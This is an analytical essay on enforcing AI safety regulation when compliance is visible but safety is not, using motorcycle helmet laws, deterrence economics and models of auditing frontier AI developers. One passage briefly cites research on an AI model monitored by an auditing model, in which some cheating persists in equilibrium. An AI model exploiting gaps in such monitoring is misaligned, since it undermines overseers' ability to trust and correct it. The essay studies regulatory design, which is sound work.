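# Enforcing AI safety requirements when compliance can be seen but safety cannot

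## Visible compliance and hidden safety

Safety regulation often relies on inspectors who can see whether someone has followed a rule but not whether anyone is safer for it. In an American state with a motorcycle helmet law, for example, a police officer can see that a rider is wearing a helmet but not whether it would absorb an impact. Only laboratory tests under tightly controlled conditions can establish that, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Motorcycle Helmets* (2015), a proposal by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to amend the federal helmet standard. Police cannot practically run such tests case by case, which the agency said discourages them from writing tickets at all.

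Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of the same problem. They watch frontier developers most closely, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some recent statutes require these developers to publish a safety framework describing the risks they test for and the safeguards they will apply. An official can check that the framework contains the required items, but cannot tell from it whether the model is safe. Nor can an official tell from a safety claim, which is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or practice has a particular safety property (that a model will refuse to help with a cyberattack, for example). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concluded that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' claims are accurate. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that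 assess AI systems and would gain from more auditing, so their remedy should be treated with some caution. Their diagnosis is harder to dispute, because much of the relevant evidence is confidential.

Visible compliance is conduct or documents that an inspector can check directly, such as wearing a helmet or publishing a safety framework. The hidden safety property is the protection that a rule exists to secure but that an inspector cannot observe directly. A proxy is something observable that a rule or an inspector uses in place of that property.

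Whether safety is hidden depends on who is looking. A laboratory can test a helmet by dropping it onto an anvil with an instrumented headform inside, which an officer at the roadside cannot do. The difficulty with helmets is therefore mostly getting the laboratory's results to the officer. For AI models, it is much less clear that anyone, including the developer, has an equivalent test.

Proxies also vary in quality. Carbon dioxide is an easy case, because a regulator can calculate a plant's emissions from its inputs without a detector. Helmet liners are harder. In 2015 NHTSA proposed to treat any helmet with an inner liner thinner than 0.75 inch (19 mm) as incapable of meeting the standard, which an officer could have checked with a thin metal probe. A thin liner is good evidence that a helmet will fail, but a thick one is weak evidence that it will pass. NHTSA had already noted in *Federal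 Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Motorcycle Helmets* (2011) that a thick liner of easily compressed sponge rubber would protect nobody, so its 2015 proposal added a compression check.

Some commenters objected that liner thickness does not correlate with safety. That seems to miss the point of a screen, which requires only that no known helmet with so thin a liner could pass. Other complaints were more practical, including one from a law enforcement organisation that the tools might hinder enforcement and put officers at risk. NHTSA dropped the plan in May 2025 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 218; Motorcycle Helmets; Withdrawal* (2025), citing doubts about the tools and the feasibility of the criteria, and American police still have no official field test for helmets.

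### How compliance and safety come apart

A safeguard can satisfy an inspector and still fail to protect in at least three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

A product may not be what its label says. "Novelty" motorcycle helmets look roughly like real ones, but in NHTSA's tests they failed all or almost all of the performance requirements. Their makers seldom certify them, and many attach a disclaimer that the helmet is not for road use. Usually a seller or the rider adds the false label later. Riders buy stickers with the letters "DOT" (for Department of Transportation) and put them on the back of the helmet. Sellers of the stickers have said the letters stand for "Doing Our Thing". In court, riders say they believed the label, and some have won. A retired New York state police lieutenant told FairWarning, a news organisation, that many officers cannot tell a novelty helmet from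 a certified one.

In its 2011 rule, NHTSA tried to make forgery harder by requiring the label on new helmets to carry the maker's name, the model and the words "FMVSS No. 218 Certified", which refer to the federal helmet standard. The rule took effect in May 2013. But no law limits the age of a helmet, so a rider can say that his predates the change, and NHTSA expected counterfeits of the old label to remain useful for many years. The counterpart in AI would be a developer that announces a safeguard but runs it on only some of its products, or on none.

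A better label does not help when a product actually meets the standard but the standard measures the wrong thing. The flaw can be small, as it was in the case of the helmet maker NexL Sports Products. The federal standard required the chin strap to hold under a given load without moving more than an inch, but it did not specify how fast to apply the load. When NexL's helmets failed NHTSA's tests in 2002 and 2003, the company replied that they had passed its own tests. NHTSA investigated and found that NexL had adjusted the rate of loading until the strap passed. Because the standard did not specify a rate, the agency decided not to take enforcement action. It added a rate in the 2011 rule.

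NexL also challenged NHTSA's impact tests because they had used speeds slightly below the standard's minimum. A helmet that fails at a lower speed will almost certainly fail at a higher one, so the error did not excuse the helmet's failure, and NHTSA called the point technical rather than substantive. But it conceded that the argument arguably had merit and rewrote the test. Even a regulator with a laboratory enforces the test as written, and the wording can stop matching the protection it is meant to ensure.

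The gap between compliance and safety can be much wider where nobody knows how to write the test. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of a rule that forbids AI developers to use racial variables. A developer could obey the rule completely, and the model could still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race. An inspector who found no racial variables in the data could correctly report that the developer had complied, but would have learned very little about whether the model discriminates.

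Finally, a safe product may be misused, or may have degraded since someone checked it. A certified helmet worn with the strap undone is an example of misuse. Coglianese and Crum describe a more serious case, the self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona street in 2018. The car carried a human operator who was supposed to take over if the system failed. Anyone looking through the window could have seen her in her seat, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone. The case does not involve misuse alone, because the software also failed. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled on a classification. An AI model's safety can degrade quickly, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it while users change what they do with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within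 days or weeks. Better labels or standards would not solve this problem, because someone has to check the product again while it is in use.

### What each kind of rule lets an inspector check

How much an inspector can see depends partly on what the rule requires. The standard account, *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), sorts rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work.

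Rules at the acting stage prescribe means: they require a particular technology, design or step, and the inspector checks that it is there. A state law requiring riders to wear helmets is an example. These rules are the easiest to enforce, but also the easiest to satisfy without improving safety. Coglianese and Lazer add that such rules demand too much of some firms and too little of others, and remove the incentive to find a cheaper or better method.

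Rules at the output stage set a required level of performance and let the firm choose how to meet it. The federal motorcycle helmet standard is mainly a rule of this kind. It limits the acceleration of a headform inside the helmet when the helmet strikes an anvil, requires the helmet to keep a falling metal striker from touching the headform, and requires the strap to hold under load. Such a rule comes closest to regulating the hidden safety property itself, but it loses most of this advantage if the government cannot measure the output or a well-correlated proxy at tolerable cost. Much of the trouble with enforcing helmet laws on American roads comes from combining a rule about riders' conduct with a performance standard. Most states with universal helmet laws require riders to wear a helmet that meets the federal standard, so officers have to judge by eye whether a helmet would pass laboratory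 tests. A series of court decisions in Washington State implied that the standard was addressed to helmet makers, not riders.

Coglianese and Lazer use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that intervene at the planning stage. These rules require a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan. American meat inspection shows why a government might want this. Inspectors used to judge carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", but microbial contamination is hard to detect that way. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing and identify the "critical control points" where they could remove or reduce each hazard. Plants also had to set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records throughout.

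An inspector under such a rule can check that the plan exists, that it covers the required elements, and that the records match it. Inspectors' other powers vary greatly between schemes. The meat inspectors can also take samples, and a plant that ships contaminated food has broken the rule however good its paperwork. The Environmental Protection Agency can visit chemical plants unannounced to see whether they have followed their own risk plans. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less and to have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require them to carry it out, so an inspector could find every document in order at a plant that had not reduced its use. The plans are also not public.

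Required disclosure is a fourth kind of rule, although Coglianese and Lazer do not count it as one. In their scheme, disclosure is either a goal in itself, when the purpose is to inform the public, or an elementary form of management regulation, when the purpose is to make managers notice what their firm is doing. It deserves separate treatment here because an inspector can tell from the published document only that the firm released it on time and with the required headings, not whether its contents are true. A law that requires a developer to publish a safety framework is a disclosure rule. If the law also requires the developer to follow the framework, it is a management rule as well, and an inspector needs to see records.

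Coglianese and Lazer base the choice between kinds of rules on two conditions. If the government can measure outputs cheaply, performance rules will work. If the regulated firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, the government can work out a good method once and prescribe it to all of them. Management rules are most useful when neither condition holds.

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is such a case because general-purpose models have too many uses for a uniform performance test and change too quickly for a fixed design rule. They accept that a narrow application, such as AI-assisted braking, could face the same test as any other brake. They propose that regulators require firms to keep their systems under continuous human oversight, like a dog on a leash.

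Management rules fit AI well, but they are most attractive where the government cannot measure the result, which also makes it hard to tell whether the rules are working. The 2003 article calls the benefits of flexibility "just potential", because a firm that is not committed to the public goal will probably not carry out a costly plan in a way that serves it. The case for management rules in AI therefore depends heavily on whether someone can check how firms carry out their plans.

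### Who checks, and when

Under self-certification, a maker declares that its product meets the standard, and nobody else has to approve it first. In the United States, makers label their own helmets as compliant, and the government can fine them afterwards if they certified fraudulently. Buyers do not always understand this. Shoei, a Japanese helmet maker, told NHTSA that some customers asked for proof that the Department of Transportation had approved their helmet, and worried that the word "certified" on the new label would add to the confusion. Self-certification is cheap and quick, and it leaves the declaration to the party that knows most about the product and gains most from a pass.

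Under prior approval, an authority examines the product or the plan before the firm may go ahead. Governments require this for some management plans but not others. The meat plants, for example, need no approval for theirs. The abandoned helmet proposal included a small approval scheme. A maker with a new material that worked in a thin liner could have petitioned NHTSA with test data, and the agency would have published a list of the designs it accepted. Approval stops a bad product before it does harm if the examiner can recognise one, but the examiner often works from the applicant's own data. The examiner also judges the product at one point in time, which matters more for a model that its developer revises every few weeks than for a helmet.

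A third-party audit is an assessment by a body other than the regulated firm or the regulator. Regulators like such audits because they stretch a small enforcement budget, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using insurers' engineers to check chemical plants. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors deep access to non-public information so they can verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against a standard. The auditor may not be independent, particularly if the audited firm pays it. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public material.

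In market surveillance, the authority tests products already on sale. This complements self-certification by giving makers some reason to fear making a false declaration, and it is how NHTSA caught NexL. The agency once expanded its programme to publish more results on helmets that failed, but found it too expensive to keep testing everything on the market, and critics pointed out that the results were incomplete. Most outside assessment of AI resembles market surveillance, since assessors work largely from public information and products that anyone can use. They can find a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but they can rarely learn the exact conditions of a developer's own tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

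## What the theory of enforcement predicts

Economists have a simple account of when someone will break a rule. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better by it than by using his time and money in some other way. If the offence brings in Y, the probability of conviction is p and the punishment is worth f in money, the offence yields Y − pf on average. For a firm that is thinking of skipping a safety measure, Y is the cost it would save. A firm that cares only about averages therefore complies when

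p × f ≥ c

where c is the cost of compliance. This is the deterrence condition.

Suppose a law requires an AI developer to publish a safety framework, which costs $1 million, and to implement the protection it describes, which costs $5 million. The fine for breaching either duty is $10 million, but the chances of detection differ widely.

| Duty | Cost of complying | Probability of detection | Expected fine | What the firm does |
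|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework (visible) | $1 million | 0.9 | $9 million | Complies |
| Run the protection (hidden) | $5 million | 0.02 | $0.2 million | Skips it |

The firm spends $1 million and expects to lose another $0.2 million in fines, whereas obeying the law in full would cost $6 million. To change the firm's decision on the protection, the regulator would have to raise the probability of detection to 0.5 or the fine to $250 million.

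For the framework, a detection probability of 0.1 would have been enough. The regulator might therefore move inspectors from the visible duty to the hidden one, but this helps only if they have a test that can find the missing protection. The probability of detection is the product of three probabilities: that someone inspects, that the inspection reveals the breach, and that the penalty survives a challenge. NHTSA's case against NexL failed at the third. If the best available test detects one unsafe model in twenty, inspecting every developer raises the probability of detection only to 0.05, and the fine would still have to be $100 million.

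### Why not just raise the fine?

In theory, raising fines is a cheaper way to deter violations than raising the chance of detection. Becker pointed out that a fine only moves money from the offender to someone else, whereas detection uses up police, courts and equipment. A 0.5 chance of losing $10 million and a 0.02 chance of losing $250 million both cost $5 million on average, so a risk-neutral firm will treat them alike. A risk-averse firm will fear the rare, large fine more. Becker noted, however, that people with judicial experience generally believe certainty of punishment deters offenders more than severity, which in his theory implies that offenders like risk. Even if that is true of burglars, it may not be true of large companies.

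A larger fine can also lead inspectors to audit less. Suppose catching a violator is worth ten times what an audit costs the inspectorate, so it audits only when it expects more than a tenth of firms to be cheating. Firms cheat only when audits are rare enough to make cheating profitable. In equilibrium, a tenth of firms cheat, and the inspectorate audits just often enough that firms expect to lose the same amount whether they cheat or comply. If compliance costs $5 million and the fine is $10 million, it audits half of all firms. If the legislature doubles the fine, the inspectorate needs to audit only a quarter, and a tenth of firms still cheat. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derived the same pattern for an AI model that solves problems and a second model that audits it, and noted that researchers have disputed whether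 the result holds in repeated games or with more players. A regulator that can commit in advance to a fixed rate of audits avoids the problem.

False accusations are a more serious difficulty, because tests for hidden properties are often inaccurate in both directions. If an inspector wrongly penalises a compliant firm with probability q, complying lowers the firm's chance of a fine only from p to q, and the condition becomes

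(p − q) × f ≥ c

Suppose a firm that skips the $5 million protection has a 2% chance of being fined (p = 0.02), and a firm that pays for it has a 1% chance of being fined wrongly (q = 0.01). The fine then has to be $500 million to deter skipping. An honest firm expects to lose $5 million in wrongful fines, as much as the protection costs, and might reasonably leave the market. If q is also 0.02, no fine is large enough, because the firm faces the same risk of a fine whether or not it pays for the protection. Becker said in a later lecture that the state should also consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. When safety properties are hidden, that likelihood matters even to a regulator who cares only about deterrence.

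Small firms also cannot pay fines high enough to make up for poor detection. A start-up with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than $50 million, however large the fine, so at a detection probability of 0.02 its expected loss is at most $1 million. The regulator would have to catch it one time in ten to make the $5 million protection worthwhile. Limited liability also makes a firm behave somewhat as if it liked risk, because it keeps the savings from skimping on safety while someone else bears the worst losses.

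### Rewarding only what can be measured

In the example above, the duty to publish a framework did no harm, because the firm would have skipped the hidden protection anyway. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) shows how such a duty can make things worse. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them well. If the tasks compete for the same effort, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get better scores but less teaching of whatever the tests leave out.

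The size of the effect depends on how strongly the tasks compete. Suppose an extra hour of documentation at an AI developer is worth 1 to the public, an hour of safety testing is worth 3, and each hour of documentation takes half an hour away from testing. The public then gains 1 and loses 1.5 from each extra hour of documentation. Leaving aside measurement error and the worker's attitude to risk, the best reward for the measured task in Holmström and Milgrom's model is its value minus the value of the other work it displaces. Here that is −0.5, so the regulator should not press for more documents. The same reasoning helps explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the job.

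This argument assumes that the worker will do some of the unmeasured task without a reward. A developer with no interest of its own in safety would neither write the documents nor run the tests if pressure weakened. The argument also assumes that the tasks compete for the worker's effort, and they may not. Coglianese and Lazer's case for planning rules rests on the hope that writing a plan makes managers notice hazards they would otherwise have missed. If it does, pressure on the visible work improves the hidden work too. I doubt there is a general answer, but whether the tasks compete should depend partly on whether the same engineers run a developer's tests and write its reports.

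A regulator can also try to make the hidden task measurable, as researchers did in the Indian state of Gujarat by having pollution auditors' readings remeasured.

### What buyers and auditors can find out

When regulators cannot see safety, relying on customers to demand it often fails, for a reason that Michael Darby and Edi Karni explained in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). A buyer can judge a helmet's colour in the shop and its comfort after a week of riding, but she may own it for ten years without learning whether it would have protected her. Darby and Karni called attributes like this credence qualities, because buyers cannot easily judge them even after purchase. Repairs are a typical case, since the mechanic who says a part needs replacing also sells the replacement, and the owner cannot tell whether the old part would have lasted.

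Competition does not remove the problem, because an honest seller cannot easily prove that he is honest. Darby and Karni thought that the wish to keep customers would limit fraud, but that some would remain because stopping all of it would cost more than it was worth. Reputation limits fraud only if failures eventually become known. A car owner gets some evidence about a repair if the car breaks down again. A company that licenses an AI model learns nothing about the model's safeguard against helping with bioweapons unless a user tries to get such help, and the victims would then probably not be the company's customers.

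Some safety properties of an AI model, however, are not credence qualities. A business will soon discover if its chatbot insults people, and a large customer can run its own tests before signing a contract. Darby and Karni's account fits best where failures are rare and severe.

Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) considers two parties who agree to share an uncertain income that only one of them observes. The other party can pay for a check that reveals the true figure, but needs to check only reports that would let the informed party pay less. In an ordinary loan, for example, the lender leaves a borrower alone as long as he repays, and examines his books when he says he cannot. Townsend also showed that checking at random can be cheaper still.

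The saving is much smaller when the reports are safety claims. Suspicious reports are unusual in lending, but every AI developer has a reason to report that its model is safe, so a regulator that checks every self-serving report will check nearly every developer. It can check a random sample instead, but then the penalty for the developers it catches must be large enough to deter false reports, which raises all the difficulties of the deterrence condition again.

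Townsend also assumed that a check always reveals the truth. This is the weakest point in applying his model to AI, and recent theory has not removed it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) worked out optimal audit policies but left noisy or partial verification as an open problem. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) allowed an audit to miss a violation. It modelled an auditor who checks whether an AI operator has removed the influence of particular data from a trained model, with neither side seeing what the other has done. But it assumed that the auditor already knows an important technical characteristic of the operator's system, for instance from a registry. That assumption is demanding for a frontier model, which even its developer may not understand well.

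### Liability after harm

Liability seems to avoid the inspector's problem because nobody has to judge in advance whether a product is safe. The firm pays if it causes harm, and since it usually knows more about its product than any official does, it can choose the best precautions. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, set out when this works. Firms' better knowledge favours liability, and so does its lower administrative cost, because the courts have to act only when something goes wrong. The arguments against it are that the firm may be unable to pay for the harm and that nobody may successfully sue.

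Rare catastrophes expose both weaknesses. Suppose that a $5 million precaution halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. It prevents $10 million of harm in an average year, so it is worth taking. But if the firm has only $1 billion to lose, the precaution reduces its expected liability by just $1 million, so the firm will not take it. If victims would win only half of their lawsuits, because the harm is hard to trace to one model among several, the reduction falls to $0.5 million.

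In a working paper on regulating AI, Guerreiro and co-authors also found that limited liability makes it hard to apply taxes set to match the harm AI may cause. Disagreement about the risk is another obstacle, because a developer who thinks an accident is impossible will not respond to a charge that depends on one happening. The researchers instead studied a combination of testing and regulatory approval, but acknowledged that it does not guarantee an efficient use of resources.

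Compulsory insurance is the usual reply to Shavell, since an insurer with its own money at risk has a reason to inspect the firm. It will help where insurers have seen enough accidents to price the risk, as they have with motorcycles but not with AI catastrophes. Regulation is not necessarily effective where liability is weak, because Shavell's point about knowledge still applies. A regulator who steps in because the courts cannot deter a catastrophe may know much less than the developer about how to prevent one. Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation.

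### Schelling's hockey players

People sometimes want the rule that binds them, although the discussion so far has assumed an unwilling firm. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, began with a *Newsweek* report on why professional hockey players didn't wear helmets even after a stick had injured a Boston player's brain. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish, but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

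Some invented numbers show how this can be rational. Suppose a helmet's protection is worth 3 to a player, and going bareheaded gives him an advantage worth 4 over an opponent in a helmet, perhaps because he sees better. If everyone is bareheaded, the advantages cancel and each player gets 0. If everyone wears a helmet, each gets 3. But the only player wearing a helmet would get 3 − 4 = −1, and the only player without one would get 4. Whatever the others do, each player is better off by 1 without a helmet, yet all of them prefer a rule that makes everyone wear one. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) stated that hockey players almost always favour such a rule in secret ballots, but I would not treat that as data, and Schelling's argument does not depend on it.

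Whether a helmet rule needs continued enforcement depends on why the players go bareheaded. If they do it for a competitive advantage, they will still be tempted to cheat after the rule is in place, and someone has to keep enforcing it. If they do it to avoid ridicule, they may follow the rule without enforcement once everyone else does. Schelling observed that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. The *Newsweek* players mentioned both reasons.

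Where the temptation remains, the rule works because a referee can see a bare head from across the rink. Detection is close to certain, so in the example any penalty worth a little more than 1 is enough. Schelling wrote that some choices are necessarily visible, while people can reveal or conceal others, such as carrying a loaded gun. Some may be impossible to reveal, so a person who hasn't fouled a public pond may be unable to prove it even if he wants to. For most of the paper he assumed that people can see one another's choices, but he warned that this is a special case and often an easy one.

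A rule that players must wear helmets does not ensure that the helmets protect them. A player who still wants an advantage can choose the lightest shell the referee will accept or remove some of the padding, and his opponents then have the same reason to copy him that they once had to play without helmets. AI developers could be in a similar position. Each might be willing to spend more on safety if its rivals had to do the same, but a law could hold them all to the safety measures that others can see while they kept competing by cutting the rest. In that case, developers themselves would benefit from an audit that let them prove what they had done.

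Schelling's simple model treats everyone as identical, but real hockey players differed, and *Newsweek* reported that many honestly believed helmets made them less effective. A rule may also be bad for the public even if those subject to it want it. Schelling noted that a group solving its own problem in this way might be conspirators organising a monopoly. When large AI developers ask for regulation, they may want protection from a race or from smaller competitors, and the argument doesn't show which.

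### Models of AI safety regulation

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, asked which firms a safety rule should target. In their analysis, the developer of a general-purpose AI model first chooses how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as healthcare, and can raise its performance and safety but not lower them. The two firms split the revenue, which rises with performance and safety, and each bears the cost of its own improvements, which rises with the square of the improvement. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both.

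Laufer and colleagues found that a weak minimum imposed on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. In their simplest example, with equal costs and an equal split of revenue, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.5. If the specialist must bring total safety to at least 0.45, the developer can cut its own safety investment to zero, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist then does only what the law requires, and total safety falls to 0.45. By the paper's formulas, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues proved that some such minimum exists whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. In simulations, the effect persisted when the firms could bargain over their revenue shares.

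Regulating both firms can do much better. In the same example, a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product doubles safety and raises each firm's profit from 0.375 to about 0.44. Like the hockey players, both firms wanted the higher safety level, but neither could trust the other to pay for its part.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, objected that this model leaves out competition between specialists and bargaining over what they pay for access. He included both, modelled the benefit of safety training on the way AI errors shrink as training data grows, and did not find the backfiring effect. Minimum standards raised safety investment whether they applied to the developer or to the specialists, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the developer out of the market. His model excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main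 concern of frontier AI laws, so it does not show whether standards would backfire there. The disagreement suggests that backfiring depends on the details of a market and is not a general reason to avoid weak rules.

The two models share a larger limitation for enforcement. Both treat safety as a quantity that the regulator can set a minimum for, and neither includes the possibility that a firm pretends to meet it. Laufer and colleagues mention strict penalties for non-compliance, but in their mathematics a firm simply cannot choose a level below the minimum. If the regulator could see only a proxy for safety, the minimum would apply to the proxy, and firms would have the same choice as in the deterrence example.

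In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* column of March 2026, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argued that current laws impose large burdens without dealing with the fact that regulators often cannot observe a firm's costs, motives or daily conduct. He wrote that companies he works with had abandoned hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than people did, because the algorithms were not worth the legal risk. He noted that the European Union's AI Act has penalties of up to 7 per cent of global revenue. If the probability of detection were 0.02, the maximum penalty would cost a violator 0.14 per cent of revenue on average.

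His remedy comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people's choices reveal what they know. The regulator offers firms two tracks. On the first, a firm opens itself fully to a certified auditor in return for lighter rules, which is a small burden for a safe firm but ruinous for one with something to hide. On the second, the firm keeps its secrets but accepts strict liability, with penalties equal to the social cost of any harm. A risky firm should prefer the second track, and its choice would reveal to the regulator that it is risky.

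Whether the menu works depends on how often the auditor recognises a risky firm. Suppose a safe firm expects to cause $4 million of harm a year and a risky one $20 million, and the audit track costs $3 million. The safe firm will choose the audit. The risky firm will do the same unless its expected penalty there exceeds $17 million. If the auditor recognises the risky firm half the time, the penalty must exceed $34 million, but if the auditor recognises it one time in fifty, the penalty must exceed $850 million. The liability track also has Shavell's problem. If the harm would come as a single catastrophe that no firm could pay for, strict liability may cost even the risky firm less than the audit. Every firm would then choose liability, and the regulator would not learn which firms are safe.

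A menu also cannot reveal information that the firm does not have. A frontier developer may mistakenly believe that its model is safe and choose the audit, and the auditor may have no better test than the developer did.

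## Road surveys and laboratory tests of helmets

Motorcycle helmet laws are among the few safety rules for which someone has counted how many people comply in appearance only. Observers for NHTSA regularly record what motorcyclists on American roads wear on their heads. Where the law requires every rider to wear a helmet, almost all do, as Schelling's argument about visible choices would suggest. But in most of the surveys, about one in eight of those helmets would probably give little protection in a crash.

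### What the federal standard tests

NHTSA issued the federal helmet standard, No. 218, in 1973. In its impact test, a laboratory fits the helmet on a headform, drops it onto two kinds of anvil so that it is hit at four sites, and measures the headform's acceleration in multiples of gravity (g). The helmet fails if the acceleration exceeds 400 g, or if it is above 200 g for more than 2 milliseconds in total or above 150 g for more than 4. In a second test, the laboratory drops a metal striker onto the helmet from 3 metres, and in a third it applies a load to the chin strap.

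The standard requires tests under four environmental conditions, so the laboratory needs four samples of each model. In 2015, NHTSA put the cost at about $2,000 a model and said its budget covered roughly forty models a year. It bought the helmets from ordinary shops. For any other model, the "DOT" label is based only on the manufacturer's claim that the helmet meets the standard.

Anyone can check a few of the standard's other requirements by eye. A helmet must cover a minimum area of the head, carry certain labels inside and have no rigid projection taller than 5 mm.

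Novelty helmets usually cover less of the head than certified ones and sit closer to it, because the liner is often just cloth and a little soft foam. Dealers sell them as "brain buckets", "beanies" and "loophole lids". Some riders find them more comfortable or stylish, and they can be cheaper. Others wear them in protest. The Governors Highway Safety Association told NHTSA that novelty helmets had become a way to show displeasure with helmet laws while evading them. Better information about the risks would not change these riders' minds.

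### What observers saw on the road

The table shows what observers recorded in states where all riders must wear helmets. The figures for 2009 and 2010 come from NHTSA's label rule, those for 2011 from its 2015 proposal, and those for 2023 from the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets*, which reports NHTSA's survey. The last column and most of the figures for bare heads are calculated.

| Year | Compliant helmet | Novelty or other noncompliant helmet | No helmet | Noncompliant share of helmets worn |
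|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 86% | 11% | 3% | 11% |
| 2010 | 76% | 22% | 2% | 22% |
| 2011 | 84% | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| 2023 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 5.7% | 12% |

In 2010, an inspector who checked only whether riders wore helmets would have reported 98 per cent compliance, even though more than a fifth of riders wore helmets that gave little protection.

NHTSA relied heavily on one year's change when it took the doubling of novelty helmets between 2009 and 2010 as evidence of how hard the police found it to enforce helmet laws. The figure fell back to 12 per cent in 2011, before any new federal rule on labels had taken effect, and nothing suggests that enforcement became harder and then easier again. The national figures for compliant helmets also changed sharply. NHTSA's *Motorcycle Helmet Use in 2009* (2009) described a slow, steady rise from 48 per cent of riders in 2005 to 67 per cent in 2009,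 but *Motorcycle Helmet Use in 2010* (2010) reported a drop to 54 per cent the next year.

Later survey results have been just as erratic. In states that do not require everyone to wear a helmet, the share of riders wearing noncompliant ones rose from 3.5 to 14.8 per cent in a single year, according to NHTSA's *Motorcycle Helmet Use in 2019*. The samples are small, and *Motorcycle Helmet Use in 2023* (2024) covered only 945 motorcyclists nationwide. Compliant use rose that year from 66.5 to 73.8 per cent, the highest figure on record, but the increase was not statistically significant. The 2023 results appear to be the latest for helmets, and comparisons with later years will need care because NHTSA redesigned the survey's sample in 2024.

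The 2010 figure is therefore a poor guide to the usual size of the problem. A better estimate is roughly one helmet in eight, and that share was about the same in 2023 as in 2011.

The surveys also show that a helmet law does considerable good even though the police can enforce only part of it. In 2011, 45 per cent of riders wore no helmet in states with partial helmet laws or none, compared with 4 per cent in states with universal laws. Compliant helmets were 34 percentage points more common in the universal-law states, and novelty helmets were 7 points more common. If the law explained the whole difference, about five in six of the riders who wore a helmet because of it chose a compliant one. States differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate. But most people who obey a visible rule apparently do not look for the cheapest way to fake compliance, perhaps because a proper helmet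 costs only about $49 more, by NHTSA's estimate.

### Injuries among riders in novelty helmets

Novelty helmets fail laboratory tests, but it is harder to show how much worse their wearers do in real crashes. The best-known figures come from a study by Timothy Kerns and Catherine McCullough, which NHTSA cited in support of its 2015 proposal. Between January 2007 and May 2008, a trauma centre in Baltimore admitted 517 injured motorcycle operators, and 244 agreed to let researchers photograph their helmets. Of these, 28 of the 50 who had worn novelty helmets had a head injury (56 per cent), compared with 37 of the 194 who had worn certified helmets (19 per cent). Ten per cent of the novelty group had a serious head injury, rated 4 on a six-point severity scale, compared with 3 per cent of the certified group.

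The study included only people whose injuries were bad enough to bring them to a trauma centre, so these percentages are not the risks of a head injury in a crash. Suppose that 100 riders in certified helmets and 100 in novelty helmets have the same crashes. Five of those in certified helmets and 20 of those in novelty helmets injure their heads. A fifth of the riders in each group, whether or not they injure their heads, have another injury that would put them in the trauma centre. The centre then admits 24 riders in certified helmets, of whom 5 (21 per cent) have a head injury, and 36 in novelty helmets, of whom 20 (56 per cent) do. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the study's percentages. In this example the true risk differs by a factor of four, but the hospital's percentages differ by a factor of less than three, because riders whom a good helmet saved from any serious injury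 are never admitted.

Deaths at the roadside probably distort the comparison in the same direction, since riders who die of head injuries before reaching the hospital are also missing from the data. Other biases could exaggerate the benefit of certified helmets. People who choose novelty helmets may ride faster or drink more, although NHTSA said the certified group's crashes were at least as severe. More than half of the patients did not agree to the photographs, and nobody knows how they differed from the rest. NHTSA warned against reading the injury rates as a measure of how well either helmet protects. Together with the laboratory failures, the study is good evidence that novelty helmets protect less well, but it cannot show how much less.

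National statistics have a similar problem. NHTSA estimated that helmets saved at least 1,483 lives in 2009, but the crash records behind that figure do not separate novelty helmets from certified ones, so the agency thought the estimate was too low for compliant helmets. Officials who record only whether a rider wore a helmet also lose some of the evidence of whether the rule works.

### What an officer has to prove

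If survey observers can often recognise a novelty helmet at a glance, a trained police officer presumably can too. If the rider contests the ticket, the officer has the harder task of showing that this particular helmet would fail the federal standard, usually despite a "DOT" label on the back. If NHTSA has not tested the model, the court may ask the state for its own test data, and the makers of novelty helmets have none.

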